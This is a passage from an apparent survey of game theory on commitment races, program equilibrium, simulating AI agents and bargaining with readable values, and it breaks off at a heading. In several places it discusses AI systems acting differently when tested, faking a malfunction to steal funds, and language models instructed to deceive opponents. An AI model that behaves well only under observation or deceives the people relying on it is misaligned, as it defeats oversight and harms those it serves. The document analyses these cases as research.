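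The parties can also end up in conflict without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and the first has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 3.3 and the second 6.7. Each system sees the other's claim as an attempt to bully it, and if both have bound themselves to retaliate, they fight over a difference of 1.7 units.

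Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not avoid this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. He attributes the rarity of ruinous threats among people today to the difficulty people have in binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't make herself do it. A program, however, might bind itself by changing its own code. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how this could go wrong in an agenda from April 2026. Two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and because verification takes time, each learns of the other's commitment too late. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, and its size depends on how quickly and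 reliably each side can check the other's commitments.

### Whether updateless agents escape the race

An updateless agent, like the traveller in Meacham's theory, follows the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs, even if it later learns something that makes a different act better. In Chicken, a driver who responds to each new fact will swerve when he learns that Ann has committed to going straight. An updateless driver follows the policy that would have been best before he knew anything about her. If a policy of sometimes driving on would have discouraged her from committing, he follows it even though she has committed.

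Defenders of updatelessness say it ends the race to commit first, which exists because learning about the other side's commitments can hurt you. An updateless agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so news can't hurt it and it has no reason to avoid it. It also has no reason to hurry, since it reaches the same policy whether it finishes its calculations early or late. If Ann can foresee that committing first won't make such an agent give way, she gains nothing by being first.

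Kokotajlo takes the opposite view, that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once and is therefore a way of joining the race. The agent's starting beliefs determine which facts it will respond to and which it will ignore, and those beliefs may be poor. Suppose two updateless agents play the version of the demand game above, and each starts out believing there is a 30 percent chance the other will commit to 9. Committing then looks worth 6.3 and waiting 3.8, so both commit and both get nothing. This happens because their starting beliefs didn't fit together, not because either was afraid of information.

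The other side can still exploit an agent that learns everything before deciding what to ignore, because that decision depends on what the agent has learned, including the other side's commitment. An alternative is for the agent to respond to everything it works out by reasoning and ignore only some of what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, but it may lose out to one that has also committed not to respond to its own later conclusions.

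Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether very intelligent agents would start from compatible beliefs. Optimists expect them to solve this problem as they solve others. Critics reply that the problem gets harder as agents become more capable, because each agent's counterpart also gets better at finding ways to take a little more. The optimists seem right that an updateless agent needn't fear learning, but this doesn't show that two such agents will agree on who gets what.

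### Perfect prediction on both sides

An older idea about mutual prediction assumes that neither side can ever surprise the other. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that two perfect reasoners in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they should compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends this argument to games in which the players' positions differ. It assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still have been true if either had chosen differently. For example, if one player had defected, the other would have foreseen it. It also assumes that players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

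The solution comes from eliminating outcomes in rounds. Each round removes every outcome that gives a player less than the most she can guarantee herself, counting only the outcomes still left. In Ann and Bob's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, so the two outcomes in which someone gets 0 go first. Cooperating now guarantees 3, because the only remaining outcome in which either player cooperates is the one in which both do. That eliminates mutual defection, so they cooperate. Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, and that if one does, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

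The method sometimes eliminates every outcome. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee at least 2 by swerving, so the method first eliminates the crash, which gives them less. Ann then gets 4 in the only remaining outcome where she drives on, so she can now guarantee herself 4. The same is true of Bob, but no outcome gives them both 4. The method therefore has no solution for the game that most resembles an exchange of threats. Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million games with three options for each player had a solution.

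*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) looks for an outcome that would still come about if everyone had foreseen it. Such an outcome always exists when players move in turn. In the harvest example, if Bob had foreseen that Ann wouldn't return his help, he would not have helped, so that outcome is ruled out. Helping now guarantees him help in return, so he helps and she returns the help. In the lane example, if Bob had foreseen that Ann would let the lane go to ruin, he would have kept paying, so that outcome is ruled out too. Stopping now guarantees that she will maintain the lane alone, so he stops. Ann keeps her promise and doesn't carry out her threat, as Gauthier recommended in 1994, although his reasoning was quite different.

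This approach relies on a very strong assumption. After Bob has helped, Ann has to accept that she can't refuse him, because if she were going to refuse, he would have known and stayed at home. Yet refusing seems as possible for her at that point as it did for Parfit's traveller once he was home. Fourny points out that it is enough for people to believe that others can predict them, whether or not this is true. He also suspects that the assumptions are inconsistent if the players can work out everything that follows from them.

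### Making collisions less harmful

The simplest remedy for a commitment race is to wait until both sides know more. But a side that waits alone may end up with a payoff of 1 while the other gets 9. It is safer for each side to make a binding promise to wait as long as the other does too. Each must verify the other's promise before either is tempted to break it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns against too much delay, because some commitments make conflict less likely or less harmful.

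The agenda is mainly about commitments of this kind, called safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. They don't require the parties to agree on what is fair, a requirement that caused problems for the other remedies.

One example is simulated conflict. Suppose two AI systems each demand 60 percent of a resource worth 100, and a war would destroy 40 and give each side an equal chance of winning the remaining 60. Each side can expect 30 from fighting. If they agree in advance to simulate the war and honour the result, nothing is destroyed, and each can expect 50. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

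Simulating a war instead of fighting it reduces the damage but can make bargainers bolder. If the war is real, a system facing a firm demand for 60 does better by accepting the remaining 40 than by fighting for an average of 30. If the war is simulated, fighting yields an average of 50, so the system refuses the demand. Each side therefore has to bargain as though the war would be real, and be able to show that it is doing so.

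The other main example is a surrogate goal. Suppose Ann sends an agent to negotiate for her and expects someone to threaten to burn down her house, which is worth $300,000. She builds the agent to care slightly more about a certain glass paperweight being smashed than about losing the house. Anyone who wants money from the agent will now threaten the paperweight. The agent gives in exactly as often as it would have over the house, so the threatener is no worse off. If one threat in ten fails and the threatener carries it out, Ann's expected loss from those failures falls from $30,000 to a tenth of the paperweight's price. This may work only if she does it before anyone has made other bargaining commitments. If the agent bargained like someone with nothing to lose, it might demand more, and the other side would have reason to object.

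Each party might refuse to join the arrangement even if everyone would gain from it. It may fear that the other side will demand more once conflict does less harm, or that someone who stays out will bargain harder against those who join. The parties may also prefer different improvements and fight over which to adopt. According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can each have reason to accept the same improvement, one that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully given in. But the proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and don't expect those who stay out to punish them.

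Developers can also rule out these arrangements by accident. If they strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one. And the 2024 result requires each party to verify how the other's policy would have responded to commitments it never faced, which a human negotiator can hardly prove about himself.

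## Agents whose programs can be read or simulated

A computer program's text determines how it responds to every possible offer, including offers that nobody makes. Anyone who can read the text or run a copy can, in principle, find out what those responses would be. The signal the other side reads is then the same decision procedure that later acts.

In a program game, each player submits a program that plays for her. Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, without seeing the other's. A computer gives each program the other's text as input and then runs both. The programs choose whether to cooperate, and Ann and Bob get the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would gain by replacing her own.

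### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Ann can therefore submit a program that compares Bob's file with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If Bob submits the same file, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game they play only once.

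This seems to conflict with Wärneryd's proof that no game can let players see each other's strategies completely and respond in any way they like. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by limiting players' responses to programs written in a fixed language in which every program finishes. Wärneryd's strategy of doing the opposite of what each listed strategy does against itself can't be written in such a language, because against its own copy it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

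People use rougher versions of the same device. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival that cuts its price then wins few customers, so the promise can keep prices at the level a monopolist would choose. A legal contract is similarly conditional, since each party has to honour it only if the other does.

Cooperation based on matching texts is fragile. If Ann's and Bob's versions of the program differ by even a blank line, the two programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Ann could add a list of other acceptable files, but she would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

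### What else the programs can enforce

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games with any number of players. Any payoffs the players can reach by randomising independently are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. Bachi and colleagues' theorem for transparent players has the same minimum but doesn't require the randomisation to be independent. Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, but a program could also reveal a private fact, such as the lowest price its owner would accept.

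In the proof, every player submits the same program, which lists an action and a punishment for each player. When it runs, the program checks which player it is acting for and compares the other players' programs with itself. If they all match, it plays the action listed for its own player. If one player's program differs, it helps hold that player to the minmax payoff.

In the demand game, the file might demand 9 when it plays for Ann and 1 when it plays for Bob, but 10 if the other player's file doesn't match. Bob gets 1 by submitting this file and 0 by submitting anything else, so he has no reason to change. A file that gives Bob 9 is just as stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a file that cooperates with its copies only one time in ten gives each player 1.2. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who submits a different file faces certain defection and gets at most 1. Programs that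 always defect remain an equilibrium too, because Ann's program can't change what Bob's does if his defects regardless of what it reads.

Readable programs can therefore hold people to almost any agreement, but they don't help them choose one. If Ann submits the file that gives her 9 and Bob submits the one that gives him 9, the files don't match, so both programs name 10 and Ann and Bob get nothing. This is Schelling's case of the two binding letters that cross in the mail. To avoid it, Ann and Bob have to agree on a file first, and they can bargain over that as hard as they would have over the money.

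### Cooperating because of a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a formal proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The axioms can prove facts about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

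Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is hard to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about the first, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science students and faculty. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

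The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Logicians have a standard way of building such sentences in arithmetic, so the self-reference is legitimate.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can reproduce, so arithmetic can also prove that S has a proof.
2. Combining S with the fact that S has a proof gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
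3. Each FairBot is searching for a proof that the other cooperates. Each finds one, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But this is S itself, so those steps amount to a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and by steps 1 to 3 both FairBots cooperate.

The general result is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The programs don't have to be copies of each other, or even use the same programming language, because the argument depends only on what each does when it finds a proof.

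The same argument can't show that they defect, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects only when its search fails. Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse design, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. The steps above, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", produce a proof of mutual defection, which each program finds and acts on.

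Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the generous design meets the FairBot type, which cooperates only on proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled this for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. Since the FairBot type never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. The generous program cooperates and gets a payoff of 0, because it can't find a proof of the defection in time.

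A real program can't search for a proof for ever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that look only at proofs up to a certain length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is large enough and defect if it is too small. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit limit that is large enough for a specific proof system as an open problem. Searching through every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long in practice. Critch and colleagues point out that programs could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, although the proof would have to be adapted to how each program was built.

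A program with a limited search also cooperates only if it can prove within the limit that the other program will cooperate. If Bob's code is too tangled for that, Ann's program defects even though his would have cooperated. Bob therefore has reason to write a program whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues think something similar could work between institutions. Suppose two companies each have a firm internal rule of cooperating once they know that the other will. They could inspect each other's rules and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would bind neither company, but reading it would trigger both rules and make it true. Like Susan's remark about the restaurant, it would be self-committing, but because of the companies' rules rather than a shared interest.

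FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but, like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, exploits the unconditional cooperator. Proving the second condition takes a stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to show that there is no proof that the defector cooperates. That requires assuming that arithmetic contains no contradiction, since anything can be proved from a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove this about itself.

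No program is best against every opponent. For any program Ann might choose, somebody could write another that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. So her best choice depends on which programs she expects to meet.

### Running the other program

Ann's program could simulate Bob's instead of searching for a proof. But if Bob's program also begins by simulating hers, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it.

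Suppose the probability is 5 percent and both players submit this program. Each run starts another with 95 percent probability, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both players always cooperate. If Bob's program always defects instead, Ann's program still cooperates 5 percent of the time. Bob then averages 1.15, less than the 3 he would get by cooperating, and Ann averages 0.95 instead of the 1 she would get by always defecting. A lower probability reduces Ann's loss but makes the chain longer. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

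In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer regard simulation-based programs as relatively robust because these programs respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same, even if the code differs by, for example, a blank line.

### Paying to simulate an AI

Often only one side has a program to read, and reading it costs money. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a client with $100,000 in savings who is thinking of letting a company's AI manage the money. If the AI works as promised, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the client and the company share equally. But the company could have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The company offers to share part of the AI's code, and for $7,000 the client can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and see what it will do. The payoffs are in thousands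 of dollars, with the client's first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Client trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Client simulates it, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Client walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation they can't do business. If the client trusted the AI, the company would do better to steal, so she walks away.

Simulation doesn't remove the problem completely. If the client always simulated the AI, the company would always make it cooperate. She could then save the $7,000 cost of simulating by trusting it blindly, and the company would go back to stealing. In the equilibrium where they do business, both sides randomise. Simulating saves the client $100,000 if the AI would have defected, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when it defects 7 percent of the time. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating, while stealing pays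 $150,000 but works only if the client trusts blindly. The company is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six, so she simulates with probability 5/6.

The company then averages $25,000. The client gets her $25,000 profit 93 percent of the time. If she simulates, she also pays $7,000 each time, which leaves her an average of $16,250. Both do better than if she had walked away, although the company still robs her in about 1.2 percent of cases.

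One might expect the client to simulate more often if it cost less, but she doesn't.

| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Client simulates | Client's average gain | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

In this equilibrium, the client simulates just often enough to make the company indifferent between cooperating and stealing. Only she pays for simulation, so its cost doesn't affect the company's payoffs. A lower cost makes the company steal less often, because at the old rate of theft the client would simulate every time. How often she simulates depends on what the company can gain. If the company could steal only $50,000, she would simulate half the time. If simulation cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk away.

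There is also an equilibrium in which the client and the company never do business. If simulating the AI costs $7,000 and the AI defects at least 72 percent of the time, the client won't pay to simulate it, so the company has no reason to make the AI more honest. This equilibrium disappears if somebody pays the client slightly more than the simulation costs.

The example resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with the company as the traveller and the client as the driver, except that the client must pay to read the company and decides each time whether to do so. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation allows an outcome better for both parties whenever the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated party. The precise condition is that both would do better than in any existing equilibrium if that party could visibly commit to an act first.

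Other games don't meet this condition. In the commitment game, where Ann gains from Bob's foresight, simulation hurts the side that uses it. It can also hurt both sides. Suppose an entrepreneur invites a partner to start a business that would be worth 100 to each. The partner will protect their profits with a four-letter password. If the entrepreneur guesses it, he can steal the money, which leaves him with 200 and the partner with −10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail, which is worth −999 to him. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the partner can safely join. But if he can simulate the partner's choice of password for less than the 100 he would gain from stealing, he will. The simulation that shows him whether the partner will join also reveals the password, which needed to stay unpredictable. The partner expects this and refuses, so both lose the business.

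Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which the parties can profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. The game would be unfair to one side if the simulator always simulated and to the other if it never did, and the disadvantaged side would refuse to play.

In all these cases, the simulated program must be the one that later acts, but the company could hand over false code or change the code afterwards. The AI must also be unable to tell whether it is being simulated. Otherwise it might cooperate in tests and steal the money later, leaving the client with nothing for her $7,000.

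### Seeing only part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues generalised this last problem. In their model, each program gets information about the other, ranging from none to its full text. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she submits, she could replace it with another that acts differently but gives the other side exactly the same information. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

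To prove this, suppose there were an equilibrium in which Ann's act was not her best reply to Bob's. She could substitute a program that looked the same to Bob's program but made the best reply. His program would receive the same information, so it would act as before, and she would gain. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so each player's act must be a best reply to the other's. Conversely, any equilibrium of the original game is still available, because players can submit programs that ignore what they read.

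For example, suppose Bob's program has only the results of running Ann's program on a fixed set of test cases. If the real game isn't among them and her program can distinguish it from them, she can change how it plays the real game without changing any test result. A "green beard", a trait cooperators use to recognize each other, fails in the same way if defectors can copy it.

The visible part of Ann's program must therefore be tied to her conduct to give Bob a reason to trust her, however large that part is. If he can read everything except the one line that determines her act, he may know 99 percent of the program and still have no such reason. This holds only if her deviation is certain to go unnoticed. In Bachi and colleagues' model, a large enough chance that Bob will read Ann can sustain cooperation.

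Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a set of eight programs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, each 1 less than in Ann and Bob's game. The set included programs that always cooperate, programs that always defect, and a type of FairBot with a limited search.

When the programs could read each other completely, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they randomise, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and they average 1.5. In the third, both always defect and get 0. Every fully cooperative equilibrium requires each player to use the FairBot type at least one time in nine. To see which group would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. All the populations that started from a random mixture became fully cooperative. When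 two more programs were added to the set, 97.5 percent of the populations did.

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability above a certain threshold, called its caution. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. The information was either behavioural, which made programs look alike if they acted alike, or syntactic, which made them look alike if their code was similar.

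Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 with behavioural information and 0.07 with syntactic information. Programs with a caution of 1, which had to be certain before they cooperated, needed full transparency. Below these thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

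The thresholds are probably low in large part because the set of programs was fixed, so nobody could write a new one to exploit the imperfect transparency. With syntactic information, for example, someone could copy a trusted program and change one word so that it defected, and the copy would look almost the same as the original. The theorem suggests what would happen if everybody could do this perfectly. The sharp thresholds also depend on an assumption about the unknown lengths of some proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

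### Language models that read and write programs

A language model can read a program much as a human programmer would, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested models on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time when they removed comments and replaced the programs' names with meaningless ones. Its accuracy was still 84.2 percent when they scrambled every name in the code, so it must have been following the logic and not just recognising labels. Programs that randomised were harder to predict.

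Those models date from 2025, and later ones are far better at programming. But Ann's prediction would be harder than the one this test required, because she wants to know what Bob's program will do against hers, and Bob may have written his to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each copy could read its opponent's last one and see how the games had gone. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches.

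The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. Taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone. All three types generally did best against the copies told not to deceive or exploit. The other two types took advantage of those copies, but only moderately. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading programs more than rarely, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

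The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still adapted to their opponents, but by rewriting their programs between stages instead of writing programs that analysed the opponent's code during play. Another language model, acting as judge, found that only 9.9 percent of later programs had no link to the opponent's previous one. The programs became simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they settled on variants of tit for tat, and more complicated in the Coin Game.

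Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to work out which type would spread in a large population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

These results show that models can read and respond to each other's programs, but not that reading makes them cooperate. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, and tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without either program reading the other. The models had probably also seen tit for tat many times in training. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly improve their own program in response to the opponent's code. This worked well in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but players in such tasks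 want much the same thing, so they have less need to trust each other.

### Strategies written in plain language

Glass (2026) concludes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that if a language model is going to read the players' code and summarise what it does, the players might as well submit the summary. Glass bases this partly on an earlier tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

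In Glass's game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all, and the recipient has no say. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English, and the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's. A language model reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass entered nine strategies and had each act as dictator towards all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

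Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the amount received, so the first units are worth the most. A dictator who shares gets a payoff of 3.43 instead of 4.11, losing 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43. Sharing with up to five others is therefore worthwhile if it persuades one more dictator to share with you.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with this strategy | 59.055 |
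| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.651 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.432 |

The other four strategies, which also shared conditionally, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Selfish came last because only Generous ever shared with it. Generous came second to last because several strategies took from it on purpose.

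Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. When Glass gave the same documents to two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 97.5 percent of the decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 96.3 percent. They disagreed only on borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was too generous. Having a model read a document is less rigorous than a proof, but it still works when somebody rewords a sentence.

When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule is consistent with both of them sharing and with both of them taking. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for FairBot, but nothing in the text of Mirror's rule does, so the judge had to choose. It chose sharing, and Mirror's high score depends partly on the judge's tendency to read such rules cooperatively.

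Strategies that favour cooperation can still punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from people who share with everyone, because they make life easier for the selfish. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from such people. The two therefore take from each other, much as two AI systems with different definitions of bullying might. Glass modelled populations in which successful strategies strongly increase their share. Of 2,000 random starting mixtures, 79.6 percent ended with Cooperation coalition, Mirror and a similar strategy in equal shares, and Generous almost extinct. In the other 20.4 percent, Chivalry did well and Generous survived under its protection. Nearly everyone shared in both cases, so little was at stake in the conflict between the two sides.

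Everyone being selfish is also an equilibrium, as it was without open strategies. Nobody can gain by switching alone, because the others will take regardless of what they read. But among the nine strategies, Selfish never does better than Cooperation coalition and sometimes does worse, so an author who is unsure what others will submit has no reason to choose it.

The judge also carries out each document as written, so no player can publish a conditional promise to share and then take the money. Glass's players get the benefits of an open strategy because the judge enforces it. A firm that publishes its policy can usually still break it.

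## Revealing what one would accept

Suppose Ann sends a program to sell her house. A buyer can read it to check that it will honour a deal, but he may also find her reservation price, the lowest price she would take, which is $15,000. If the house is worth $20,000 to him, there is a surplus of $5,000 to share, and he can now offer $15,001 and expect the program to accept. Ann's promise is credible, but she would get only $1 of the surplus.

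Someone's plans can be readable without his values being readable. Parfit's traveller needs the driver to see that he will pay what he promises, but he doesn't want her to see that the ride is worth $1,000,000 to him. If she saw that, she could ask for $999,000 instead of $1,000, and he would still gain by agreeing.

Knowing someone's reservation price isn't always enough to exploit it. Schelling's house buyer made a bet that he wouldn't pay more than a certain price, which made paying more too expensive. He got that price even though the seller knew he would otherwise have paid more. Knowing a reservation price is most useful to someone who can make a final offer, which the other side can only accept or refuse.

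### Splitting the difference

Suppose Ann has a machine that Bob might buy. Her cost of parting with it and its value to him are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The two numbers are independent, and each party knows only their own. Both submit bids at the same time. If Bob's bid is at least as high as Ann's, they trade at the midpoint of the two bids, and otherwise she keeps the machine.

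If Ann and Bob traded whenever his value exceeded her cost, the average gain would be 1/6, or about $167. Honest bids would achieve this, but neither wants to bid honestly. Ann can ask slightly more than her cost, which raises the price in every trade that still happens and loses only trades in which she would have gained almost nothing. Bob has the same reason to bid below his value. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, Ann bids two-thirds of her cost plus 1/4, and Bob bids two-thirds of his value plus 1/12.

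If Ann's cost is $300, for example, she asks for $450. If the machine is worth $600 to Bob, he bids $483 and they trade at $467. If it is worth $500 to him, he bids $417 and they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of $400.

Setting one bid equal to the other shows that they trade only if Bob's value exceeds Ann's cost by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size g has probability density 1 − g, so the average gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about $141. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

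The table compares average gains when different values are readable.

| Readable values | How they set the price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Midpoint of the two bids | $70 | $70 | $141 |
| Neither | Seller makes a final offer | $42 | $83 | $125 |
| Buyer's only | Seller makes a final offer | $0 | $167 | $167 |
| Both | Midpoint of value and cost | $83 | $83 | $167 |

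When Ann makes a final offer without knowing Bob's value, she does best to ask for a price halfway between her cost and $1,000. If her cost is zero, she asks for $500. If Bob values the machine at $800, he then gains $300 because she can't tell him apart from a buyer who values it at $500. Economists call this gain an information rent. If Ann can read Bob's value, she asks for almost exactly that much, so every worthwhile trade happens but his rent disappears.

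If Bob made the final offer instead, being readable would not hurt him, because Ann would accept any price above her cost, whatever she knew about him. If both are readable, all the surplus is available, but nothing determines the price. The even split in the last row is one possibility among many, as in the demand game.

### The theorem and the premise that readable values remove

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, as long as both parties are free to stay out, no equilibrium of any bargaining game in this example has higher average gains than the bidding equilibrium above. Another procedure could therefore recover the missing trades only by losing at least as much, on average, from other trades.

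Their general theorem concerns a buyer and a seller with independent private values. Each value can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. If each party must expect not to lose by taking part, and nobody outside subsidises them, no procedure can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem covers haggling of any length, because any equilibrium of any procedure has the same results as a procedure in which both parties report their values to a broker and have no reason to lie.

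The difficulty is that honest reporting needs a subsidy. Suppose the broker charges Bob Ann's cost and pays Ann Bob's value whenever they trade. Neither party's report affects their own price, so neither gains by lying. But the broker pays out more than he takes in, and the shortfall is the whole surplus, an average of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that 1/6 is also the smallest subsidy that would work in this example.

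The ranges have to overlap, because otherwise a fixed price between them would suit everyone. The values also have to be spread over the ranges. If Ann's cost is either 1 or 4 and Bob's value is either 0 or 3, they can trade at 2 whenever both are willing.

If values are readable, the premise that they are private no longer holds, and a procedure doesn't have to reward anyone for honesty if a lie would be obvious. Reading one side's value is enough to make all the worthwhile trades happen, but that side gains nothing from them. Suppose only the value of Bob, the buyer, is known. If the price is even slightly below it, a seller whose cost lies between the two will refuse a worthwhile sale, so the price has to equal Bob's value for every such sale to happen.

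### Proving one's value voluntarily

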